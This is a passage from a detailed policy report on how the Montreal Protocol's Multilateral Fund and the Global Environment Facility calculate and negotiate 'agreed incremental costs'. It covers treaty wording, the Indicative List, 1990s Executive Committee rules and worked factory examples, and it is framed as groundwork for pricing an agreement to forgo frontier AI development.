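# Agreed incremental cost: how environmental treaty funds decide what to pay, and what the formula would have to count for frontier AI

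## What an incremental cost is

Agreed incremental cost is the measure two international funds use to decide how much to pay developing countries for protecting the global environment. It is the extra cost, as agreed by the payer and recipient, of an environmentally better course of action over what the country or firm would have done anyway. The Multilateral Fund serves the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) serves treaties on climate change, biodiversity and several other subjects. Governments designed the formula to price a switch between technologies, such as a refrigerator factory's move to a different coolant. It is much less clear that the formula can price giving up an activity. It would have to do that if one government wanted to pay another to forgo frontier AI development, the training of AI models at or beyond the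 most capable level yet reached.

A country that pays to protect the ozone layer gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a country must spend $10 million to stop using a chemical that destroys ozone. Its own people gain $1 million in better health, and people elsewhere gain $100 million. If the government counts only its own country's costs and benefits, it will leave the chemical in use. A fund can change that decision by covering the difference. According to GEF training slides on the website of UN-Water, the UN's coordinating body for water, the facility pays only for activities that countries would not ordinarily undertake because the benefits do not justify the costs. A dispute arose at the GEF over whether a fund should pay the gross incremental cost ($10 million here) or the net incremental cost ($9 million, after subtracting the country's own gain).

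### The two funds

The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to enable developing countries to comply with the treaty's limits. Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 10*, developed countries pay into the fund according to the United Nations scale of assessments, and their payments must be additional to other aid. The money goes to Article 5 countries, which are developing countries whose low use of the controlled substances entitles them to funding and later deadlines. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counts 147 of them in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

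All the parties together set the fund's overall policy, and an Executive Committee of seven Article 5 countries and seven others runs it. The committee's decisions need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so that, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* page, "neither donors nor recipients dominate". If all fourteen members vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, a study of the fund's early work, calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". The parties refill the fund every three years. In Kigali in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, made up of $360 million in new money and $335 million in carryover, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

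The GEF has a wider job. It began as a pilot programme at the World Bank, and governments restructured it in 1994 under a founding document called the Instrument. *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (GEF, 2023) lists five fields of work: biodiversity, climate change, international waters, land degradation, and chemicals and waste. The GEF pays for global environmental benefits, meaning gains to the world as a whole rather than to the recipient country. Donor governments replenish it every four years through pledges that they negotiate within a burden-sharing framework (GEF, 2025). A country can receive grants if it meets the criteria of the convention concerned. For grants outside the conventions' financial mechanisms, it can qualify if it is eligible for World Bank financing or for certain technical assistance from the United Nations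 Development Programme. A Council of 32 members makes the decisions, with sixteen members from developing countries, fourteen from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Where the GEF acts for a convention, the Council must follow the policies and priorities set by the convention's member states.

### The formula and a worked case

In its basic form the calculation is a subtraction:

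**incremental cost = cost of the alternative − cost of the baseline − savings**

The baseline is what the country or firm would have done, and spent, without the agreement. The alternative is what it does because of the agreement. Savings are the firm's gains from the change, such as lower electricity bills, that have not already been subtracted from the alternative's cost.

A hypothetical refrigerator maker uses an ozone-depleting coolant. Converting its plant costs $400,000. It spends $300,000 a year on materials, and the ozone-safe substitutes cost $60,000 a year more. The fund covers two years of that difference. Over the same two years, the new equipment saves the firm $20,000 in electricity.

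| Item | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of the plant | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Materials, two years | $600,000 | $720,000 | $120,000 |
| Electricity saved, two years | $0 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $1,100,000 | $500,000 |

The firm's claim is $500,000. The $400,000 is its incremental capital cost, the one-time expense of converting equipment. The $120,000 is its incremental operating cost, the extra running expense after conversion, which is counted for only two years. From year three the firm will still be paying $60,000 a year more for materials, and it will have to absorb that sum or pass it on to its customers. The limit comes from the Montreal Protocol parties' Indicative List of the categories of cost that the fund may meet, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*. The list allows recurring costs only for "a transition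 period to be defined".

The $600,000 is not an incremental cost because the firm would have bought those materials with or without a treaty, so it stays out of the claim. Suppose half the firm's machinery had also worn out and it was about to spend $150,000 on replacements. That sum belongs in the baseline too, so the claim falls to $350,000, even though the firm installs the same new plant and the benefit to the ozone layer is the same. The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007) traces the principle to governments' similar concern that GEF money should add to existing development finance, not replace it.

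Once the firm has converted, nobody can observe the baseline, which is what would have happened if it hadn't. The firm also has an incentive to claim that its old machines would have lasted another twenty years. The same office, by then renamed the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, describes working out what would have happened without GEF money as a constant challenge, and finds the concept appealing but limiting.

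Because the incremental cost has to be "agreed", the parties can settle on a figure they could otherwise only estimate. If the fund's committee decided to cover one year of more expensive materials, it would offer the refrigerator maker $450,000, and if it decided to cover three years, it would offer $550,000. The firm's accounts can't show which number of years is correct, so somebody has to choose one. The GEF's *Guidelines for Project Financing* (2011) set out the steps. The applicant describes business as usual, identifies the global environmental benefits that the project would add, and explains why the extra elements need GEF money. The recipient country then consults the GEF's secretariat or one of its partner agencies to settle the agreed incremental cost, and they also consider what other sources can pay.

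The agreed sum can therefore differ from the calculated one. In the same guidelines, the GEF acknowledged that it had historically paid more than a strict incremental analysis would justify, because many of the problems were new and it wanted to encourage innovation. The 2007 evaluators thought that early negotiation over the baseline and the expected global benefits secured the extra benefit, rather than the calculation, which came mostly at the end of project design. The calculation can still help such a negotiation, since each side has to say which line of the table it disputes, but it cannot settle the dispute alone.

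### Three treaty wordings

Governments worded the promise to pay incremental costs in three slightly different ways. The Montreal Protocol requires its financial mechanism to meet "all agreed incremental costs". The 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions require developed countries to meet "agreed full incremental costs". The GEF's Instrument uses "agreed incremental costs", without "all" or "full".

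The order of the words makes some difference. In the ozone treaty, "all" comes before "agreed", so the fund must pay every cost that the parties have accepted as payable, but not other costs, even if a factory really incurs them. In the two conventions, "full" sits next to "incremental", so on a plain reading the parties must agree on the whole increment, and an agreement to cover half of it would fall short. Under the Instrument, which omits "full", the GEF pays the agreed incremental costs of measures to achieve "agreed global environmental benefits", so an applicant needs agreement on the benefit as well as the cost.

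A GEF grant under the climate or biodiversity convention has to satisfy both the convention's wording and the Instrument's. Although the conventions refer to "full" incremental costs, the GEF Evaluation Office found that the GEF funded on average less than 40 percent of the costs of global environmental benefits, and other sources paid the rest. This is arguably consistent with the conventions, since a country may agree to let others pay part of the increment, but it shows that the word "full" guarantees little by itself when the costs must also be "agreed".

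The treaties also differ on who must agree on the costs. Under the ozone treaty, the parties together set the criteria and a list of cost categories, and the Executive Committee applies them, so a refrigerator maker in one country faces the same rules as its competitor in another. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 20. Financial Resources*, each developing country agrees its costs with the institution that runs the convention's financial mechanism, within policies and a list set by all the parties. The climate convention has a similar arrangement, though its wording leaves some doubt about whether the country and the funding body must agree on the costs or on the measures.

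Article 20 also ties how far developing countries carry out their commitments to how far developed countries provide the money and technology. A country that thinks its agreed sum is too small can therefore argue that it owes less action. In *Agreed full incremental costs* (1994), a paper of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate Change, the climate convention's interim secretariat advised governments that the method of calculation would be important in determining how much money developing countries received.

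### Four things it is easily confused with

"Full cost" and "full incremental cost" can be very different amounts. The full cost of the refrigerator maker's conversion and two years of materials, after savings, is $1.1 million, while the incremental cost is $500,000. The climate convention uses both terms. Developed countries owe the agreed full costs of the reports that developing countries must submit under the convention, and the agreed full incremental costs of measures such as cutting emissions. The convention covers the full cost of reports because a country wouldn't have written them without the convention, so the baseline is zero and the entire cost is incremental. Applicants to the Green Climate Fund, a newer fund under the same convention, still have to choose between full and incremental costs, and the fund checks which they have requested when it reviews each proposal.

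An incremental cost payment also differs from damages. A court awards damages for a past loss that the payer wrongfully caused. The incremental cost payment covers the added cost of a change that the recipient is about to make, and it requires no finding of fault. Someone with skin cancer from decades of other countries' emissions therefore has no claim on the Multilateral Fund, although the refrigerator maker that contributed to those emissions does.

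An incremental cost is roughly the least that a recipient could accept without losing money over the period covered, which can be well below a market price. Suppose that the converted factory spares the rest of the world $5 million of harm. In an open bargain, its owner could hold out for $2 million or $3 million, and the buyers would still gain. Under the formula the owner gets $500,000, and almost all of the gain goes to everyone else. This is the formula's great attraction for the payers, but it is a weakness for the recipient, because a firm or country that receives exactly its incremental cost avoids a loss and gains nothing by joining.

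Opportunity cost is the value of what someone gives up by not pursuing an activity, whether or not any money is spent. As long as the factory keeps making the same refrigerators in the same numbers, it gives up very little beyond its extra spending, so its incremental cost and opportunity cost are close. The GEF's 1996 policy included this condition. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's summary, the alternative had to deliver the same domestic benefits as the country had planned under the baseline.

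Suppose the factory closes instead of converting. Before closure, it spends $2 million a year on wages, materials and everything else, and sells its refrigerators for $2.3 million. The baseline cost is $2 million a year and the cost of closure is zero, so the formula gives an incremental cost of minus $2 million a year, which implies that the owner should pay the fund. But the owner has lost $300,000 a year in profit, and the workers have lost their wages. The formula misses these losses because it doesn't include revenue. Adding revenue gives an incremental cost of $300,000 a year for the owner. Paying that amount would be lost-profit compensation, which covers what a producer would have earned had it stayed open, and calculating it requires a forecast of the sales the closed factory would have made.

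The ozone negotiators' Indicative List includes costs from the "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of capacity that produced controlled substances, and the Multilateral Fund lists closing production facilities among the activities it finances.

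## 1987 to 1992: how the ozone treaty came to promise incremental costs

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its parties to freeze and then halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. The parties also agreed to help those countries obtain safer substances and technologies, but set up no fund to pay for them. Benedick (2005), who negotiated for the United States, later told a Senate committee that the treaty had imposed substantial short-term costs to guard against speculative future dangers.

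China and India had not joined the treaty when its parties met in London in June 1990 to strengthen it. Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), told the meeting that the existing parties accounted for over 90 percent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, but he was worried about future growth. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), he said that two of the missing countries held over a third of mankind, and that such countries needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase" of industrial development. The treaty let developing countries use up to 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year, which would have allowed two billion people 600,000 tonnes a year. India was still making less than 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1990s, according to figures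 in *The Montreal Protocol*, a review of the treaty's first decade by the Indian environmental group Development Alternatives.

At an ozone conference in London in 1989, both countries had warned that they would not sign unless developed countries, which they blamed for most of the damage, paid much of their costs, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. According to a news report on the Sikh Heritage Education website, they asked for a fund to cover the switch to more expensive chemicals. India also pressed for technology. Developing countries wanted to make the substitutes themselves, but Western manufacturers held patents on some of them and, the Los Angeles Times reported, did not want to give away research that had cost them millions and then face cheaper competitors. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, told the industrialised countries to sell India the technology or change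 their laws.

### The early estimates

Nobody knew what the switch would cost. Brazil, China, Egypt and India had begun national studies, but when negotiators met in Geneva in May 1990, the chairman thought the results were too preliminary to add much, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990). The negotiators were discussing UNEP's own rough figures, which it set out that month in *The proposed tripartite functions in the Funding Mechanisms for Montreal Protocol* (1990).

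| Item, 1991 to 1993 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Capital spending in countries already in the treaty | about $120 million |
| Capital spending in a longer list of countries, including China and India | $100–120 million more |
| Technical assistance | $15–18 million |
| An executive committee | $3 million |
| Total, as UNEP rounded it | $240–260 million |

An American representative put the total at $150–200 million. China came to London in June with its own estimate that it would need about $40 million for the first three years, close to Tolba's figure. The parties settled on $160 million, plus up to $80 million as more countries joined. The maximum of $240 million was at the bottom of UNEP's range, and China alone would have needed half of the extra $80 million by its own estimate. Britain similarly pledged at least $9 million, and up to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

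These sums covered only three years, and they were small next to what India later said it needed. Development Alternatives puts the net cost of India's whole national programme at about $1.6 billion. The fund had approved some $24 million of that in four years. The group complained that the definition of incremental cost was too simple and left out many of the real costs.

### Why the donors accepted a formula

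Not all the donors wanted a formula or a new fund. In Geneva one delegation proposed to pay the agreed incremental costs out of the World Bank's existing resources, with any further contributions voluntary. UNEP did not name the delegation in its record, but it was probably the American one, because the Los Angeles Times reported a month later that the United States had reversed its position after pressure from Margaret Thatcher and others. Every other delegation that spoke on the point supported additional money. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, and China asked for grants from a fund under the parties' control, on top of existing aid.

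The meeting records do not show any donor arguing for the formula over its rivals, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances and from the conditions that donors attached. Discretionary aid had a poor record at this scale. UNEP reviewed four existing programmes as possible models. One, the Tropical Forestry Action Plan, had produced project ideas worth over $400 million but raised only small sums, after long delays. Another, an energy programme, had completed studies in 60 countries, but its donor funding was uncertain and recipients showed little commitment to following up the studies. UNEP concluded that none of the four, except perhaps the International Fund for Agricultural Development, had managed transfers as large as the ozone treaty would need. The donors also needed China and India to accept permanent limits, and neither was likely to do so in return for money that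 a donor could withdraw the following year.

Donors couldn't have known the cost of an open-ended transfer, though it would have reassured the recipients. The formula limited their payments to temporary extra costs, and the parties set the fund's budget every three years. In London they added a line to the treaty's preamble stating that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". The American share was $13.3 million a year. Donors were already thinking about climate change, where the sums could be far larger, and one major potential contributor agreed to the programme on the understanding that it would set no precedent for other negotiations. The last paragraph of Article 10 therefore states that the arrangement is without prejudice to any arrangements on other environmental issues.

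The donors also avoided a formula based on blame by dividing the bill according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which mainly reflects a country's ability to pay. Several of them spoke of the polluter-pays principle, and negotiators had considered dividing the bill by each country's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, which would have made the contributions more like damages.

The formula had another advantage over ordinary aid for recipients. The fund's terms of reference allowed the World Bank and the other agencies to apply only considerations that were relevant to effective and efficient projects and consistent with the parties' criteria. The Bank could not, for example, make a grant to a refrigerator factory depend on the country cutting its food subsidies.

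By the end of the London meeting, the delegates of China and India had said they would recommend joining, and both countries attended the 1992 meeting as parties. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, found that access to the fund was a major reason China ratified. The treaty's trade rules must also have been a reason. Parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its foreign suppliers and customers.

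### Article 10, phrase by phrase

The London meeting wrote the formula into the treaty as a new Article 10. The article provides for a financial mechanism that "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of the Article 5 countries, so that they can keep to the treaty's limits. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) reproduces a draft that Tolba had circulated a month earlier, and the changes made to it show what the negotiators cared about.

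The draft set out a duty to meet costs without stating a purpose. The final text adds "in order to enable their compliance", so a cost counts only if the country incurs it to meet the treaty's limits. If a factory modernises because its customers want better refrigerators, the fund doesn't cover the cost.

The word "all" applies to the financial mechanism as a whole, which can include direct aid from one government to another. In the paragraph on the Multilateral Fund, "all the agreed incremental costs" in the draft became "the agreed incremental costs" in the final text. The change probably made little practical difference, because the fund's terms of reference allow a country to ask the fund alone for everything it is owed.

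The fund pays "on a grant or concessional basis as appropriate", and a concessional loan has easier terms than the market offers. Many delegates in Geneva thought that a country should receive a grant whenever the change would leave it with a net financial burden, and Tolba described this as the general understanding. A firm that spends an extra $400,000 on conversion and later saves $500,000 can repay a concessional loan from the savings, but a firm that saves nothing needs a grant.

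Tolba's draft would also have made developing countries' obligation to comply "subject to" finance and technology. The donors got softer wording in the amended Article 5, which says that a developing country's *capacity* to meet its obligations depends on the finance and technology promised in Articles 10 and 10A. A country that receives too little is still bound by the treaty, but it can notify the other parties that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they do.

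### The Indicative List

Article 10 left the parties to decide on "an indicative list of the categories of incremental costs". Negotiators had agreed on a first version in Geneva, and the parties adopted a revised one in London. The list has three groups of costs, ranging from those of the chemical's maker to those of the finished product's owner.

The first group, the supply of substitutes, is for countries that make or import the chemicals. It covers the cost of converting existing plants, building new ones with capacity equal to what the country has lost, and importing substitutes, as well as net operating costs. For conversions and new plants, it also covers patents, designs, extra royalties, training, and research to adapt the technology to local conditions.

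The patent items were a partial answer to India. The fund could pay for a licence, so a patent holder would not have to give its research away, but this helps only if the holder will sell one. Under the new Article 10A, governments must take "every practicable step" to see that technology reaches Article 5 countries on "fair and most favourable conditions", but a government may not be able to force a private company to sell. In London, a delegate from a developing country complained that developed countries passed laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but claimed they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology.

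The second group, use in manufacturing, covers firms that put the chemicals into products, such as the hypothetical refrigerator maker. They can claim for converting equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, research and development, and operating costs, which normally include raw materials. The third group, end use, covers people who own equipment that already contains the chemicals. If a hospital has to replace a cooling system before it wears out, the cost of replacing it early is incremental. Other incremental costs in this group include collecting and recycling old chemicals, destroying them where this is cost-effective, and providing technical help to reduce leaks.

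Four general principles apply to all three groups, and they leave a good deal to argue about. Evaluators should choose "the most cost-effective and efficient option", but they must also take account of the recipient's national industrial strategy, and the list doesn't rank these two requirements. If a country could import substitutes at an extra cost of $2 million or build its own plant for $5 million, importing would be more cost-effective, but the plant would fit the country's strategy if that strategy is to make its own chemicals.

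The rule against double counting is hard to apply because costs move along the supply chain. Suppose a chemical company spends $3 million converting its plant and raises its prices to recover the money. Its customers, the refrigerator makers, then have higher operating costs. If the fund pays for both the conversion and the refrigerator makers' added costs, it pays the same $3 million twice. The list requires only "careful scrutiny" to prevent this.

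Savings count "on a case-by-case basis", at both the strategic and the project level. The refrigerator maker's lower electricity bill is clearly a project-level saving. But if the new refrigerators also use less power, the families who buy them save money too, and so may the country if it imports fuel. Subtracting those gains would reduce the firm's grant even though the firm never receives them. The principle allows evaluators to count these gains but doesn't require it, which leaves the decision to later criteria and guidelines.

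The fourth principle suggests why the list allows recurring costs only for a transition period. It describes the money as "an incentive for early adoption" of safer technologies. An incentive can stop once the firm has switched, provided it was large enough to make the firm switch, whereas a fund meant to compensate firms would have reason to pay for as long as the extra cost lasted. The Executive Committee decides how long the transition period should be in each sector.

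### Payment for idle plants

Nearly everything on the list is a cost of switching from one technology to another. The exception is the item for costs from the "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of a plant. It applies only if the plant produced controlled substances and the owner has not replaced it with converted or new capacity to make alternatives. An owner who does replace it claims the cost of the replacement instead. This item therefore comes closest to paying someone to give up an activity.

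The list does not specify how to measure the cost of retiring a plant early. Consider a CFC plant that cost $10 million, was built to last twenty years and closes after twelve. If the investment is spread evenly over the plant's life, $4 million remains unrecovered. But if the plant would have earned $1 million a year in profit for the remaining eight years, its owner has lost $8 million, before discounting future profits. The first general principle includes the phrase "capital abandonment", which it aims to reduce, and this suggests the lower figure, but "costs arising from" early retirement could cover either. The Executive Committee had to settle the question later, when it began paying producers to close.

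The item also covers only existing plants. At the London meeting, one developing country's representative said that the country had been forced to turn away potential investors because of its CFC quota. That country had given up factories, jobs and tax revenue, a loss that no item on the list covers. The first principle mentions "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues", but as outcomes to avoid when choosing a project, not as costs to reimburse. Tolba had wanted incentives for countries to skip the CFC phase, but the list was written mainly for existing factories, so a country with few CFC factories had few costs to claim.

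### What changed between the versions

The most important revisions came in the few weeks between Geneva and London.

| Subject | Geneva, May 1990 | London, June 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed costs | "might be covered" | "once agreed are to be met" |
| Form of payment | "reimbursement" | "funding" |
| Who sets the time scale for each sector | The parties | The Executive Committee |
| Costs not on the list | Decided under the parties' guidelines | Decided by the Executive Committee, within the parties' criteria |
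| Idle plants | "subject to agreement on a cut-off date" | "taking into account any guidance" on cut-off dates |

The first change turned a possible payment into an obligation, though only for agreed costs. The second matters to firms without cash, because "reimbursement" implies that a firm spends first and claims afterwards. On idle plants, the Geneva wording barred claims until governments had agreed on a cut-off date, which stops firms from building new capacity in order to be paid for closing it. The London wording let recipients claim without such a date.

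The 1992 revision was much smaller. In 1991 the parties ordered a review of the list based on the Executive Committee's experience, in UNEP's *Decision III/19*. The version they approved in Copenhagen in November 1992, UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, has the same items and principles. The only change of wording is that "the following list is indicative" became "the following list is indicated". This looks like a slip, because the title still includes the word "indicative" and the committee can still accept costs that are not on the list under the same paragraph.

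The list's legal status did change. In 1990 the London amendments were not yet in force, so the parties created a temporary fund by a separate decision and attached the list to that decision. The amendments took effect on 10 August 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Three months later, in UNEP's *Decision IV/18*, the parties approved the list as the one Article 10 requires and made the fund permanent from January 1993. The committee put what it had learned into its own project rules, which the 1993 handbook prints as separate annexes. UNEP's online version of the list still has the 1992 wording.

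### Who does the agreeing

The list leaves the Executive Committee to set the time scales, give guidance on cut-off dates, work out how to treat savings and decide on unlisted costs. Whoever controlled the committee would largely control what "agreed" meant. For example, a donor majority could decide that extra operating costs lasted six months, while a recipient majority could choose ten years.

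The 1987 treaty gave the biggest users of the chemicals more weight, because tightening its limits required a two-thirds vote by parties representing at least half of the parties' total consumption. In London the parties replaced the consumption test with a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, and they used the same double majority for the fund. The United States wanted a permanent seat on the committee, on the grounds that it would pay 25 percent of the money. Stephen Yong of Malaysia replied that developing nations were "not prepared to accept environmental colonialism", as the Los Angeles Times reported. Under the final terms, no country has a permanent seat. Each group chooses its own seven members, and the developed countries chose the United States as one of their first seven.

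When all fourteen members vote, any four members of one group, or any five members overall, can block a decision. A deadlock favors the donors, because the fund owes nothing for a cost until the committee accepts it. The donors keep their money while the factory waits for funding. The recipients' leverage comes from the notification procedure in Article 5 and from the donors' own interest in seeing the chemicals phased out.

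Tolba's draft gave the fourteen seats on the committee to "experts", but the final terms give them to governments. This suggests that the parties saw the agreed cost as something to negotiate as well as calculate. The committee decides on projects with agreed incremental costs above $500,000. For smaller projects, a recipient can ask the committee to review a funding decision it disagrees with.

The committee's chairman told the Copenhagen meeting that it had so far taken every decision by consensus. It had approved 60 projects to eliminate more than 30,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, a fifth of what the treaty's developing countries consumed, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). But many countries had not paid their contributions, and India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* named France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands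 among those in arrears. The chairman warned that the committee's work would stop completely without more money, and he asked any party that wished to avoid paying to say so openly.

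## 1991 to 1999: from a list of costs to payments to factories

The Indicative List set out categories of cost but no amounts. A refrigerator maker could learn from it that the fund paid for converting equipment, but not whether to expect $500,000 or $300,000. The Executive Committee worked out the missing rules over the following years, often because a project raised a question the existing rules didn't answer. It made many of them in 1995, when developing countries were asking for more money than donors had pledged for the year.

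By the end of that year, claims followed a fairly settled series of steps. The fund's secretariat and the agencies that ran the projects established what equipment the firm had and how much of the chemical it used. They checked the replacement technology and added up the extra capital and running costs, less any savings. They then made deductions, including for exports, and divided the result by the kilograms eliminated to see whether the project was cheap enough.

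### The factory before conversion

A government that applied directly had to describe its project in about ten pages. Under the guidelines in the Ozone Secretariat's 1993 handbook, it explained why it needed the project, which private firms the project involved and how the costs fitted the Indicative List. It also estimated the cost per kilogram of ozone-depleting substances eliminated.

That last figure gave firms a reason to overstate their use of the chemical, because a larger quantity made a project look cheaper. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995), the committee decided to count either the firm's use in the year before project preparation or its average over the previous three years. If a project's data differed significantly from the country's national programme, the government had to update the programme and explain the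 change. Agencies also had to specify any old equipment they would destroy, since a working CFC machine could otherwise end up in another factory.

The baseline also needed a price for the old chemical, and the treaty was affecting that price. At the parties' 1994 meeting in Nairobi, one representative argued for using the lower prices from before the treaty, according to UNEP's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1994). Suppose CFCs cost $2 a kilogram before the treaty and $4 now, and the substitute costs $7. A firm that uses ten tonnes a year has an extra annual cost of $50,000 at the old price and $30,000 at the current one. The representative was right if the baseline is a world without the treaty. But a firm deciding whether to convert this year compares $7 with $4, so $30,000 is enough to cover the rise in its bills.

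### The new equipment

The committee's 1994 guidelines called for a technical review of each project. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Sixth Meeting of the Parties* (1994), the technology had to be proven, viable, transferable and cost-effective, and could not have an unacceptable effect on the environment.

The hardest choice concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. A factory that converted to HCFCs would have to convert again later. In Nairobi some representatives defended them as important transitional substances in which many developing countries had already invested, while another wanted a faster phase-out. The committee first left the question to be settled sector by sector, then adopted a presumption against HCFCs. Anyone who proposed them for the insulating foam in household refrigerators had to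 justify the choice fully and estimate the cost of the second conversion.

Hydrocarbons avoided the second conversion, but they are flammable, and the safety equipment made them more expensive. The committee therefore subtracted 35 percent from the cost of hydrocarbon projects in its cost-per-kilogram test, though the firm could still claim the full cost.

Once the reviewers had accepted a technology, they calculated the incremental capital cost. For car air conditioners, the committee accepted proposals only from makers of complete units, not parts, which made it harder for two firms to claim for the same conversion. The committee also told agencies to negotiate technology fees for groups of factories where they could, so that the fund wouldn't pay the full fee at every site.

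New machines are often better than the ones they replace. In November 1995 the committee decided that the cost of "avoidable technological upgrades" was not an incremental cost, and it adopted methods that the World Bank had prepared as guidance for measuring these upgrades. Suppose the refrigerator maker chooses a $500,000 production line that is faster than its old one, when a $400,000 line would do the same work as the old one. The fund would pay only $400,000.

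The argument for this rule is that the extra $100,000 buys faster production, which the firm could have bought without any treaty. If the fund paid for it, the firm would get a windfall. The firm's best reply is that machines as slow as its old one may no longer be on sale, so it would have to accept the improvement in order to convert. The rule largely allows for this because it covers only "avoidable" improvements. Engineers must still decide which cheaper machine the firm could have bought, and they can disagree about that as easily as about how long the old one would have lasted.

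The technical disagreement reflected a broader one about the fund's purpose. In Nairobi one representative asked whether an instrument of environmental protection should be allowed to degenerate into a constraint on development. Another, who defended the committee, agreed that the fund should support development, but in an appropriate and sustainable way. A fund aimed mainly at development would have reason to buy the faster machine, but one that pays only the incremental cost would not.

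### Running costs and savings

The committee set different periods for incremental operating costs in different sectors. For most rigid foam projects it allowed up to two years. For household refrigerators it kept several options:

- 10 percent of the incremental capital cost, paid in advance
- six months of extra running costs at current prices, paid in advance
- one year of extra running costs, adjusted to prices at the time of payment, when the converted plant was running

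The rule ended with the words "whichever was greater". The hypothetical refrigerator maker spends $60,000 a year more on materials and saves $10,000 a year on electricity. The three options would give it $40,000, $25,000 and $50,000, so if prices stayed the same it would choose the last, the one-year payment. But if CFCs became more expensive before the new plant opened, the old materials would cost closer to what the new ones do. If the old materials rose by $30,000 a year, the one-year payment would fall to $20,000, and the firm would have done better with an advance.

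Recipients didn't always want a longer period. For portable fire extinguishers, the committee had traditionally counted four years of costs or savings. In 1995, to encourage conversion, it cut the period to six months for the next three years. A shorter period is an incentive only if conversion lowers running costs, because the fund subtracts the savings from the grant. A firm that spends $100,000 on conversion and then saves $20,000 a year would get $20,000 under the four-year rule and $90,000 under the six-month rule.

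In 1994 the committee decided that projects that saved more than they cost could receive concessional loans but not grants. Aerosol projects were particularly difficult because the firm might not receive all the savings from filling cans with hydrocarbons instead of CFCs. Some firms only filled cans under contract for other companies, so part of the saving might go to the wider economy. The committee continued to count savings in this sector but acknowledged that they were hard to measure and could not always be applied to a single project.

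When conversion raised a factory's running costs, one of the main disputes was how long the fund should cover the increase. One representative in Nairobi complained that the committee had shortened this period "from meeting to meeting" and was now seeking two years or even one. Another accused some members of interpreting the rules restrictively to reduce their own contributions. The representative who defended the committee denied that its view of incremental costs was becoming more limited.

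The committee had a practical reason to limit the payments. In 1994 it reported that running costs for household refrigerators had a "great impact" on the fund. It kept a one-year limit for household refrigerators in December 1994 and set a two-year limit for most rigid foam in November 1995. Both limits were close to what the first speaker had feared. Neither side could derive the right limit from the treaty, because the Indicative List left the length of the transition period open.

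### Exports, foreign owners and new plants

The committee reduced the grant if a firm exported much of its output to developed countries. It used average exports over the three years before the application and applied this scale:

| Share of production exported to developed countries | Share of incremental cost covered |
|---|---|
| 10 percent or less | All of it |
| More than 10 and up to 70 percent | Reduced by the export share minus 10 percentage points |
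| More than 70 percent | None |

A firm that exports 30 percent of its refrigerators to developed countries therefore loses 20 percent of its grant. The rule probably exists because developed countries were due to end their own use of CFCs by the end of 1995, so an exporter to those markets had a commercial reason to convert anyway, and part of its conversion belongs in the baseline. The scale is rough, since a firm that exports exactly 70 percent still gets 40 percent of its costs, while one that exports 71 percent gets nothing. Exporters of farm and fishery products were exempt from the reduction.

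Donors wanted a stricter rule for the factories that made the chemicals. In UNEP's *Draft Decisions for Consideration by the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995), the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and three others proposed that the fund not pay to convert, replace or retire a chemical plant to the extent that the plant had produced for export. Brazil wanted the parties to treat trade in the chemicals between developing countries as part of those countries' "basic domestic needs", which the treaty let them keep meeting during their extra years.

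The committee also funded only part of the cost when a multinational owned a share of the firm. If it left out a 25 percent foreign share, for example, a claim of $450,000 would fall to $337,500. The treaty promises the money to Article 5 countries, and a parent company in a rich country can presumably pay for its own share. But the ozone layer is equally affected whoever owns the factory, and if the parent refuses to pay, the factory may go on using CFCs until the country's deadline. In 1995 the committee still had to decide what to do if a local firm came under significant foreign ownership after winning approval for its project.

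In late July 1995 the committee adopted its first general cut-off date for conversions, after which it would not consider projects to convert newly installed capacity. It cited technological advances, which makes sense because a firm that bought CFC equipment in 1996 could usually have bought something safer. The cut-off also removed an incentive to install CFC equipment and then ask the fund to replace it. The date fell in the same week as the committee's meeting, so firms had no time to install new machines before the rule took effect.

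The cut-off date changed what the baseline meant. A factory built in 1996 might use 50 tonnes of CFCs a year and need $400,000 to stop, but its agreed incremental cost was zero. The committee accepted a less accurate measure of what firms would do without the fund's help because a more accurate one would have encouraged them to build more factories that used CFCs.

### Dollars per kilogram

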